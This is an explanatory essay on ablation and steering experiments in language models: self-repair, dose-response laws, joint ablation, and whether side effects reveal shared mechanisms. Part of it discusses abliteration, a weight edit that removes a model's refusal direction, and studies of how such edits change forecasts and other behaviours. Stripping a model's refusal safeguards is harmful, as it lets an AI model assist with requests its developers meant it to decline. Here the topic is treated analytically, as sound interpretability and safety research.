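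McGrath and colleagues gave this model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the score the model converts into a probability. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to that logit. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although we might expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can disrupt later layers too.

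McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer had added, for two reasons. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the loss, so ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. They warn against reading a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

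They also show that a total effect of zero can have two opposite meanings. Let the output be y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. If f always equals -x, the output is zero with or without x, so x never influences it. If f is normally zero but replaces x when x is ablated, ablation again leaves the output unchanged, even though x normally produces all of it. Ablating x alone can't distinguish the two cases.

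In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

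One contributor they found is the rescaling of the residual stream just before the output. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so rescaling amplifies what remains. If S and S' are the lengths before and after the ablation, and D is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response the logit changes by

(S/S' - 1) × logit + (S/S') × D

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream becomes about 2 percent shorter, so that S/S' = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets around 30 percent of a head's contribution on average. A directional ablation can produce the same effect.

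Neurons that partly cancel what a head writes also contribute to self-repair. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair on a given token, but they differ between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

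### The dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, later units respond to an ablated component in the same fixed proportion as in the intact model. The ablation changes the signal these units respond to without activating anything new.

They tested this by asking four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict, which they call the core. Giving these neurons the activity they had on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

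They then set the core to a series of doses. If a neuron's activity is a on a statement and a' on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a')/2, and a dose λ sets the activity to

m + λ(a - m)

At a dose of +1 the activity is normal. At 0 it sits at the midpoint, which carries no signal about whether the statement is true. At -1 it equals the partner's activity, which reverses the signal.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced the unit's activity with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. The units were neurons and parts of attention heads, each of which writes along one fixed direction. Their contributions followed the equation

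E = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and "gain" is how strongly, and with which sign, the unit responds to that signal. For a unit with own = 0.5 and gain = -1, the contributions are:

| Dose on the core | State of the signal | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | -0.5 |
| 0 | Removed | +0.5 |
| -1 | Reversed | +1.5 |

The unit's gain is -1 in every row, but an experimenter who compared only the first two rows would see the unit switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, as if the model had activated a backup. Suppose the core itself adds 3 to the margin and the contributions add up. Removing the core's signal then lowers the total from 2.5 to 0.5, a fall of 2 instead of 3, so the core looks less important than it is.

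Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative gain a counterweight and one with positive gain a relay. Of the 81 units they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The ratio might differ among other units, because the researchers chose these 81 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity.

A backup that switches on only after a certain loss would contribute the same amount until that point and then more. To look for such a threshold, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and -1 and used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and -0.5. The predictions explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation (R²), depending on the model family, and the median error was 9 percent of a unit's range. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though they note that other smooth curves might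 fit too. The response levels off beyond a dose of -1, so they claim the law only between -1 and +1.

Within that range, compensation was sometimes only a neuron opposing the right answer less strongly. In Gemma, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" went from -2.1 to +1.1 as the dose fell from +1 to -1. But in Qwen, the strongest counterweight rose only from -5.7 to -1.0, so it still opposed the right answer at a dose of -1. Both neurons reached large positive values only at doses far outside the normal range.

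There is other evidence that these responses exist before any ablation. A unit's gain tended to be larger when the direction it reads more closely matched the direction the core writes, as computed from the weights alone (rank correlation 0.73). However, this match predicted the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the gain. The base versions of the chat models showed similar responses.

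### How much the dose law explains

All responses within a forward pass come from fixed weights, so in one sense the capacity for self-repair must exist before the ablation. Under the law, the response is also proportional to the signal, which needn't be true.

It also suggests why self-repair looks so noisy. Setting a component to a constant v gives a dose of

λ = (v - m) / (a - m)

which varies between prompts. Take the earlier example in which the component along the formality direction averages 6 on formal prompts and 2 on casual ones. The midpoint is 4, so projecting to zero gives formal prompts a dose of -2 and casual prompts a dose of +2. The ablation overcorrects the formal prompts and doubles the casual signal in the others. For a pair with components of 4.2 and 3.8, the doses are -20 and +20. Mean ablation has the same problem in a milder form, because the overall mean is seldom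 the midpoint of a particular pair.

This could account for some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it on ordinary text, where a prompt has no obvious partner. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task in four models and from the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may need another explanation.

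The two studies also differ on rescaling. In each of three models, Ahmad and colleagues examined one strong counterweight and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of its response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent might suggest. They note that replacing a signal with its opposite, unlike deleting it, need not shorten the stream. Rescaling may therefore matter much more after a deletion than after a reversal, which makes a single explanation for all self-repair less likely.

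Applying the law to directional ablation is an extrapolation. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activity of one or two neurons, whereas a directional ablation removes what every component writes along a direction. We can define the dose in the same way, but later units may not respond linearly to it.

To find out, an experimenter could set the dose along r directly:

x' = x + (λ - 1)(r·x - m)r

where m is the midpoint between the two classes. This leaves x unchanged at λ = 1 and sets its component along r to the midpoint at λ = 0. Partial ablation isn't a substitute. Halving the component in the formality example changes it from 6 to 3 on formal prompts, a dose of -0.5, and from 2 to 1 on casual prompts, a dose of +1.5. The signal on formal prompts is already partly reversed at half strength.

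Measuring a side effect at several doses helps to interpret it. If arithmetic margins decline steadily between +1 and -1, the model probably uses the signal along r, or something that varies with it, for arithmetic. If they fall only at -2 or beyond, the unusual activations at those doses are a more likely cause. If they stay level at first but start to fall while activations are still in the normal range, a backup may have made up for small losses until it reached its limit.

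### Ablating candidate parts together

Ablating a single component may have no effect even if two components produce the whole signal. In the example of immediate adjustment, removing A alone has no effect because B replaces it, and removing B alone has no effect because B was supplying nothing. Removing both eliminates the signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activity, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone.

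Their main example is again the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the right name lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was helping to preserve the answer.

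These heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not dormant as a group. Their contribution grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads, which fits a standing negative gain. "Backup" and "counterweight" may therefore describe the same heads. Under either description, the effect of removing only the main heads understates the main heads' role.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues rank components by how much their ablation effects grow after the main components are removed. This method ranked a random known backup above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads first. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected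 by chance. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, however, the average rank correlation between growth in ablation effect and independently measured repair was only 0.12, so the method is better for suggesting candidates than for measuring compensation.

Two ablations can have a large joint effect on accuracy even when neither part compensates for the loss of the other. Suppose a model answers correctly with a margin of 3, and each ablation lowers the margin by 2. Either ablation alone leaves a margin of 1 and a correct answer, while both together leave a margin of -1 and a wrong answer. Judging by accuracy alone, the parts would seem to compensate for each other, but the losses in margin just add up.

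Lesioning two structures together can also damage a third area that neither lesion alone affects much. Bell and Bultitude describe monkeys that had mild problems recognizing objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, and severe problems after losing both. Researchers took this as evidence that both structures were responsible for recognition memory. But the surgery had also damaged nearby cortex, and damage to that cortex alone caused similar problems. Later researchers destroyed both structures while sparing the cortex and passing nerve fibers, and found no deficit.

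The same can happen with two directions that overlap. Let r1 and r2 have a cosine of 0.8, and let v be the direction in their plane at right angles to their average. The cosine between v and each of them is only 0.32 in absolute value. For an activation that lies along v, ablating either r1 or r2 reduces the component along v by 10 percent, but ablating the whole plane reduces it to zero. If arithmetic depends on v, the result looks like compensation between r1 and r2 even if there is none. Ablating v alone would show this, because arithmetic performance would fall as much as it does when the whole plane is ablated.

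To remove the plane spanned by r1 and r2, the experimenter should project out r1 and the part of r2 at right angles to it. Projecting out r1 and then r2 itself generally leaves a component along r1, because subtracting a multiple of r2 puts some of r1 back. The controls for a joint ablation should also remove two random directions of matched strength.

Even a precise null result doesn't rule out compensation. An equivalence test can show that the ablated model does arithmetic about as well as the intact one, but not that the intact model does arithmetic without using r. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, the models retained their performance on SimpleToM after the ablation, but the intact models might still have used the ablated direction for that task. An experimenter could check for compensation by finding the later components whose outputs changed most under ablation, then repeating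 the ablation with those outputs fixed at their values in the intact model. If performance then dropped, but didn't drop when other components were fixed in the same way, compensation would probably explain the null result.

### Training after a permanent edit

Reorganization becomes possible when someone edits a model's weights and then trains it further, which is closer to a patient's recovery than anything that happens within a forward pass. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested for such reorganization in three older language models fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently each one responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

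In DistilBERT, a small model with 66 million parameters, removing the neurons lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Someone who tested only the retrained model would find a loss of 0.009 and might conclude that the removed neurons had hardly mattered. The representation of locations had partly moved to earlier layers and to neurons that had responded to similar concepts before the removal.

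This is clear evidence that a model can recover from severe damage, but weaker evidence about a specific concept, because removing half of a model's neurons damages much more than that concept. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, removing the same number of neurons at random lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, a bigger drop than removing the location neurons caused. The retraining also used labeled examples of the lost task, so the models may have relearned it rather than drawn on surviving abilities.

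A permanent directional edit may be easier to undo than the loss of neurons. The edit stops components from writing along r but doesn't change the components that read r. Further training can therefore restore the old signal by changing the writing weights again. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model can develop a route that doesn't use r should reapply the edit after every training step, so that nothing can write along r.

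Recovery under these conditions could still depend on a backup that existed before the edit. Joint ablation can help test for this too. The experimenter would find the components that support arithmetic in the retrained model, then ablate the same components in a copy of the edited model saved before retraining. If this removed arithmetic ability that had survived the edit, those components were already compensating. If they mattered only after retraining, and the same training didn't make them matter in an unedited model, the edited model probably reorganized in response to the edit.

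## Deciding whether a side effect shows a shared mechanism

Two behaviors share a mechanism if the same components perform the same computation for both when the model runs normally. Suppose ablating a direction linked to refusal makes a model more optimistic about share prices. A shared mechanism might consist of attention heads and MLPs that estimate how badly things could go, both when the model decides whether to refuse a request and when it forecasts a price.

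This definition excludes three cases. If different components write along the ablated direction for each behavior, the behaviors share a direction but not a mechanism. If one MLP helps recognize both dangerous requests and company names, the two behaviors use it for different computations. If a component affects forecasts only when an ablation activates it, it plays no part in normal forecasts.

A researcher who claims that behaviors share a mechanism should also specify which computation they share. All of a model's answers go through the same final step, which turns the residual stream into token probabilities, so in a trivial sense every pair of behaviors shares a mechanism.

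A single behavior may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behavior, on several variants of the same task. Circuits found for one variant often failed on another. If neither variant's circuit works for the other, the variants probably rely on different mechanisms. If only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. The paper also found that when data from two tasks are mixed, existing methods can merge distinct mechanisms into one circuit. Finding a single circuit in pooled data on refusals and forecasts therefore wouldn't show that the two share a mechanism.

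### What good evidence of sharing looks like

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) makes a strong case for a shared mechanism. The researchers used tasks about beliefs, photographs and computer code in which a record can differ from the current state of things. For example, a person may believe that a ball is still in a box after someone has moved it, and a photograph may show a scene that has since changed.

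Very similar sets of attention heads mattered in all three tasks. The researchers then selected 22 heads that responded to whether the belief and reality differed, leaving out those that ranked highest for a change in the answer. They estimated a direction for each head from each task, and added or subtracted these directions while the model did the tasks. Directions from one task also worked in the others, where they outperformed random directions of the same length. When the researchers applied the same directions to the wrong heads, the margin between the two answers changed by no more than 1 logit.

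This supports both parts of the definition, because the same heads matter in each task and their signal has a similar effect. Leaving out the heads most closely tied to the answer also makes it less likely that the tasks share only a late preference for one answer. The components that supply information to the shared heads may still differ between tasks.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to grammar. The researchers searched for a subspace that controls a construction, such as subject-verb agreement, in one language, then intervened on the same subspace in other languages. The interventions transferred significantly better than two controls. Success in the first language alone would be weak evidence, because an optimized subspace can work through a dormant pathway. Transfer to languages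 outside the search is stronger evidence, although one dormant pathway could affect several languages.

### Rival explanations

A side effect of an ablation provides much less evidence than these transfer tests. It shows that two behaviors changed together, which could happen in at least seven ways. The table gives a prediction that helps to separate each explanation from the others, with r as the ablated direction:

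| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared computation | In the intact model, a signal from the components behind one behavior, inserted at those components, also changes the other behavior |
| Overlapping directions | The side effect disappears when the experimenter ablates only the part of r at right angles to the other behavior's direction |
| Off-distribution disturbance | Random directions that disrupt unrelated output equally have the same side effect |
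| Diaschisis | Random directions don't have the side effect, and giving the affected component the average value along r removes it |
| Release | Adding a moderate amount of r to the intact model weakens the behavior that the ablation strengthened |
| Changed response style | The change follows the wording or format of a question and also appears on unrelated topics |
| Faulty files or software | The side effect disappears when both models receive identical tokens and run with identical settings |

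Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, release is compatible with a shared computation, since one estimate of risk might both cause refusals and hold back optimistic forecasts. Some tests also fail to separate two explanations. Projecting to the mean should remove a side effect whether it comes from off-distribution activations or from diaschisis, so telling these apart also requires the random directions.

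To test for a change in response style, an experimenter can ask the same question in opposite forms. Suppose that an ablation raises the share of "yes" answers to "Will the price rise?" by 12 points and lowers it for "Will the price fall?" by 4 points. If optimism and a tendency to say yes simply add up, then

change in optimism = (12 - (-4)) / 2 = 8 points

change in saying yes = (12 + (-4)) / 2 = 4 points

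Someone who asked only the first question would overestimate the change in optimism by half.

### Stock forecasts after an edit to refusal

Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove a refusal direction, and some developers publish abliterated versions of open chat models. In a July 2026 draft, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła tested whether such edits also change decisions unrelated to refusal.

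Fafuła had four models, the original and edited versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, play the research director of an investment fund. The models read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether its share price would go up or down. The experiment covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, and each model made each decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Weekly price changes are almost impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models probably reflects inclination more than skill. The original models never refused the task.

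Each model also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence against its own decision. The table shows the difference between the edited and original versions, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Upward bets (points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | -0.008 (-0.010 to -0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of self-criticism (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
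| Words of doubt, per 100 words | -0.95 (-1.11 to -0.80) | -2.17 (-2.25 to -2.09) |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

The increase in upward bets is the most reliable result. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. Fafuła could not properly test a second prediction, about decisions with very low confidence, because almost no decisions fell below the chosen threshold. The results on words of doubt are exploratory because Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run.

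Fafuła emphasizes that confidence rose in Qwen but fell in Gemma. The two families clearly differ, but the fall in Gemma is less than one hundredth of the scale, about 7 percent as large as the rise in Qwen. The average doesn't show all of the change in Gemma, where the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent, although Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

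Stated confidence and actual choices may also depend on different signals. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a steering vector based on task instructions. After the researchers removed a component they regard as a shortcut, the vector kept about 60 percent of its effect on how models described their own risk-taking, but only about an eighth of its effect on their choices, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In Fafuła's study, the edited Gemma model stated slightly less confidence but bet about as consistently as the others. Each of the four models made the same bet in all five repetitions 91 to 95 percent of the time. A change in stated confidence is therefore poor evidence about the process that chooses the bets.

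### Two errors in files and software

In the main study, which used the models' weights at their published precision, low-confidence answers became more common in Gemma after the edit and stayed close to zero in Qwen. An earlier pilot had suggested that the edit removes doubt, because the edited model gave fewer low-confidence answers. But the two models in the pilot had gone through different quantizers, programs that store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

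The pilot models were also much less stable, giving mixed answers over five repetitions on 45 percent of decisions, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main study. Fafuła discarded the pilot and attributes its instability largely to a complicated prompt and the low precision.

The second error was in the main study. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into input text. This template wrapped the instructions in brackets and quotation marks and replaced line breaks with visible codes, so the two Gemma models received different prompts. Fafuła discarded all the results from the edited model, checked that both models received the same tokens with the original template, and collected the results again. The faulty run had also shown more upward bets, and the evidence for this was stronger in the new run, so the template error did not create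 the main result.

The audit makes faulty files an unlikely explanation, but it leaves one gap. The edited models come from a developer who has not fully published the editing procedure, so they may contain other changes. If the edit was a pure projection, the difference between an original matrix W and its edited version W' is

W - W' = r(rᵀW)

Every column of this difference should be a multiple of r, apart from small rounding errors, and comparing the matrices would show whether it is. Fafuła computed a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every weight file, but a hash can show only that two files differ, not how.

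### Which explanations survive

Fafuła compared the edited models only with the originals and did not test a model with a random direction removed. This is the study's most important limitation, because general disturbance to the model from the edit could explain the increase in upward bets.

Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise and broken formatting, while the edited models followed the required format and changed in a consistent direction. This makes severe damage unlikely, but a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed because the original models passed the format checks close to 100 percent of the time. A disturbance can also have a consistent effect. If a model bets on a rise whenever the evidence seems unclear, any edit that makes it worse at interpreting the evidence would increase upward bets.

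Suppose an experimenter removed 20 random directions, each of which disrupted unrelated output as much as the real edit did. Gemma's increase of 12.2 points in upward bets would be exceptional if the effects of these removals had a standard deviation of 3 points, but unremarkable if it were 10 points. Agreement between the two families adds only a little evidence, because two effects with random signs agree half the time.

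The control is more informative if the experimenter compares individual items as well as totals, because gains and losses can cancel in the totals. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, removing a random direction made the model switch between asking and not asking a clarifying question on only four of 50 items in one half of the data and on none in the other.

Release also remains possible. Fafuła rejects it because the original models had no refusals to remove, and because a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both families. Neither reason rules it out. A refusal direction may suppress some answers without causing a refusal, as it seems to do when a model denies noticing an injected concept. And although confidence did not rise in both families, upward bets did, and release could explain that increase.

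A change in response style is at least as plausible. Both edited models wrote longer criticisms, with fewer words of doubt and more concessions. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism might reflect a generally more positive or agreeable manner. Longer explanations probably did not cause the upward bets, because the bet comes first in the list of fields the models had to fill in. If they wrote the fields in that order, they chose before explaining. Asking about topics other than finance, and asking which shares will fall, would test whether the change is specific to forecasts.

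Overlapping directions could explain why confidence changed differently in the two families. Ablating r subtracts c(r·x) from the activation x's component along another direction, where c is the cosine between the two directions, and the sign of either factor can differ between models. Itai and colleagues give some reason to expect an overlap between refusal and doubt. They found that steering along the direction for refusing harmful requests also affected how often a model declined questions beyond its knowledge, while random vectors had no effect. Fafuła proposes comparing the refusal direction with one for optimism or caution, but leaves this to future work.

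The study doesn't test for diaschisis or a shared computation. It also doesn't establish Fafuła's conclusion that the edit disturbed "an unrelated decision mechanism", because a model might use the same estimate of risk for refusals and forecasts. These edited models do make different decisions from the originals, which supports the weakest of the five claims for the edit as a whole, but not yet for the refusal direction in particular.

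### How common side effects are

How strongly a side effect supports a shared mechanism depends partly on how often side effects occur without one. Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviors gives the best available estimate of that rate, although it is about steering rather than ablation.

The researchers steered each of their three models toward 47 to 52 behaviors, using five strengths and 96 prompts that ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. They fitted a straight line to each behavior's score against steering strength. The average slopes form a matrix with the steered behaviors as rows and the measured behaviors as columns. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

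Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of behaviors showed a significant side effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9. If most pairs don't share a specific mechanism, then roughly 33 to 50 percent of pairs without a shared mechanism still show a side effect. Even if every pair with a shared mechanism showed a side effect, observing one would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by only two or three. Odds of 1 to 10 would rise to about 3 to 10 at best. A particularly large or unusual side effect could be stronger evidence.

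The size of a side effect is also a poor guide to whether two behaviors share a mechanism. Which behavior was measured explained, on its own, 34 to 49 percent of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behavior was steered explained only 5 to 15 percent. Some behaviors apparently change easily whichever direction is used. Before concluding that optimism has a special connection with refusal, we would need to know how much optimism changes after interventions on other behaviors.

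The main pattern in the side effects runs from elaborate to terse answers. Length explained at most 19 percent of the variation, so the pattern isn't only a matter of length. About half of the significant side effects changed little after the researchers removed this pattern from the data. These are better candidates for specific connections between behaviors.

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. From ordinary answers, they estimated a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at an earlier one, and a direction p_j at the later layer that tracks behavior j. The predicted effect of steering along v_i on behavior j is

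p_j · (W v_i)

This allows the effect of steering along v_1 on behavior 2 to differ from the effect of steering along v_2 on behavior 1, which a cosine can't do because it is symmetric. For example, let v_1 = p_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = p_2 = (0, 1), and let W have rows (1, -0.4) and (0.3, 1). The two steering directions are at right angles, but steering along v_1 raises behavior 2 by 0.3, while steering along v_2 lowers behavior 1 by 0.4.

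For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. These side effects therefore partly follow patterns already present in the model's normal activations, which suggests that they aren't only a reaction to unusual states. However, W captures correlations between layers, so a correct prediction doesn't identify the components responsible.

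Steering and ablation change activations differently, so a large entry in the matrix is a reason to test an ablation for the same side effect, but not enough to predict the result with any confidence.

### Harmful and beneficial side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods covering both kinds of intervention on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods ablate a direction. One sets the component along that direction to zero throughout the model, and the other sets it at a single layer to its average on the contrasting prompts. The other three add a vector. The researchers tried to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured side effects on the other datasets in a collection of 18.

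They call these side effects entanglement and summarize them as

E = √[average of (score after - score before)²]

The average covers all datasets outside the targeted area. Harmful changes made up 84.3 percent of the sum of squared changes, but only 52 percent of changes by count (515 of 990). Another 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

The two figures can differ. For example, if one score falls by 10 points and three rise by 4 points each, the squared changes total 100 for the harmful one and 48 for the beneficial ones. The harmful share is then 68 percent, although only one of the four changes was harmful. The 84.3 percent therefore means that the harmful changes tended to be larger.

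Mostly harmful side effects don't tell us much about mechanisms, because we might expect the same pattern from general damage. Developers train chat models to score well on many of these measures, so an arbitrary disturbance has more room to lower scores than to raise them.

The differences between areas are more informative. For interventions on refusal, the results were:

| Area | Entanglement (points) | Harmful share of squared changes |
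|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, such as flattery | 12.9 | 99% |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

General damage should also have affected reasoning, so it can't easily explain the whole pattern. Some of the contrast may come from how the behaviors were measured. Another model judged social behaviors from free text, where a change in tone can affect the score, while the reasoning tests counted correct choices. However, the moral judgment tests also used fixed choices, and their results changed about ten times as much as those for reasoning. These figures pool ablation with methods that add a vector, so they don't show the effect of ablation alone.

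The researchers normally excluded interventions that changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much. When they dropped this rule, entanglement often more than doubled for interventions on refusal and hallucination. One likely reason is that the interventions this rule excludes disturb the model more. But they also have stronger intended effects, and a shared mechanism would make their side effects larger too.

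Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that directions for unrelated concepts overlap. They don't claim to have found shared mechanisms, and their measurements don't distinguish the overlap hypothesis from the alternatives.

### From one model to models in general

Neuropsychologists have long disagreed about how much they can learn from one unusual patient. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, argues that the field relied too heavily on rare, striking dissociations. One such case proves that the pattern can occur, but generalizing from it to everyone assumes that all brains have the same cognitive organization, which Goldberg considers probably wrong.

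Goldberg, a native Russian speaker who also speaks English, never learned the names of many flowers and fishes in either language. Goldberg points out that an examiner might report a selective loss of these words after a stroke and draw conclusions about how the brain stores them. Goldberg compares general brain damage to a flood that covers the valleys and spares the peaks, so that small differences in earlier ability look like strong dissociations.

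Testing the intact model first shows which abilities were missing before the ablation, but it doesn't rule out general disruption as the cause of a selective loss. An ability that was already weak may fail after a disturbance that a stronger one survives. Since different models have different weak abilities, the same general disturbance could produce different selective losses in each.

Defenders of single-case research reply that a group average may describe none of its members. For example, the change in confidence that Fafuła measured averages +0.05 over the two families, but it was -0.008 in one and +0.109 in the other. Results for each model should therefore come before any average. The number of models also matters separately from the number of prompts, since the 21,600 decisions provide precise information about only two pairs of models.

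If the two families were a random sample of models, finding the effect in both would be weak evidence that it is common. Even if only 22 percent of models showed it, two randomly chosen models would both show it about 5 percent of the time, since 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05. For ten randomly chosen models to all show it that often, about 74 percent of models would have to show it.

Models from different families are also not independent samples, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train on the output of other models. Two families may therefore learn the same association between caution and pessimism. The effect would then be real in both, but might be absent in a model with different training data. The replication may also reflect a shared artifact, since Fafuła's edited models came from the same developer and received the same Polish prompt in the same role. Edits by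 another team and questions about other subjects would help to rule this out.

Siu and colleagues found that interventions on refusal severely harmed moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B but had little effect on it in Qwen-2.5-7B. Reblitz-Richardson also found a clear loss in Llama-3.1-8B, using different questions. The loss in that model is therefore unlikely to come from one team's choice of questions, but it doesn't occur in all language models.

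A side effect that goes in opposite directions in different models limits general claims even more. When Siu and colleagues intervened to reduce hallucination, political answers moved left in Gemma-2-2B and right in Llama-3.1-8B. Such interventions may change political answers, but we can't say in which direction. Hallucination and political answers might still share a mechanism within each model, connected differently in Gemma than in Llama.

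### Tests in order

The tests below start with those that take the least work. If one fails, the results of later tests are usually hard to interpret. The claims are the five set out at the beginning, which range from a change in behavior to a division into modules.

1. **Check the files and software.** Give both models the same tokens at the same precision, and confirm that the edit changed only what it was meant to change. A remaining difference supports claim 1, that the intervention changes the behavior, but only for the edit as a whole.
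2. **Compare r with other directions.** Use random directions that cause equal disruption and directions fitted to unrelated behaviors. If the side effect of r is clearly larger, claim 1 holds for this direction in particular.
3. **Stay within the normal range.** Set the component along r to its ordinary average, then raise and lower it within the range that occurs on real prompts. If the behavior changes steadily, this supports claim 2, that r contributes to the behavior in normal operation. The sign of the change shows whether r promotes or suppresses it.
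4. **Measure other behaviors.** Reverse the wording of questions, include unrelated topics, and use equivalence tests for abilities that seem unchanged. If the effect is limited to a few behaviors, this supports claim 3, that the contribution is selective.
5. **Test for overlap and lost drive.** Ablate only the part of r at right angles to the other behavior's direction. Separately, supply the average value along r to the affected components. A side effect that survives both tests does not establish claim 4, that the behaviors share a mechanism, but two of its main rivals become less likely.
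6. **Identify the components.** Find the components behind each behavior separately in the intact model, then transfer their signals between the two tasks. If the same components matter and their signals work in both, this supports claim 4. Restoring those components to their normal activity in the ablated model should also remove much of the side effect. For the opposite version of claim 4, that the mechanisms are separate, the experimenter needs a double dissociation and evidence that different components do the work.
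7. **Extend the tests to many abilities.** Claim 5, that the model is divided into modules, requires groups of abilities that depend on largely separate components. Repeating any of these tests in models with different training data shows how far the corresponding claim applies beyond one model.
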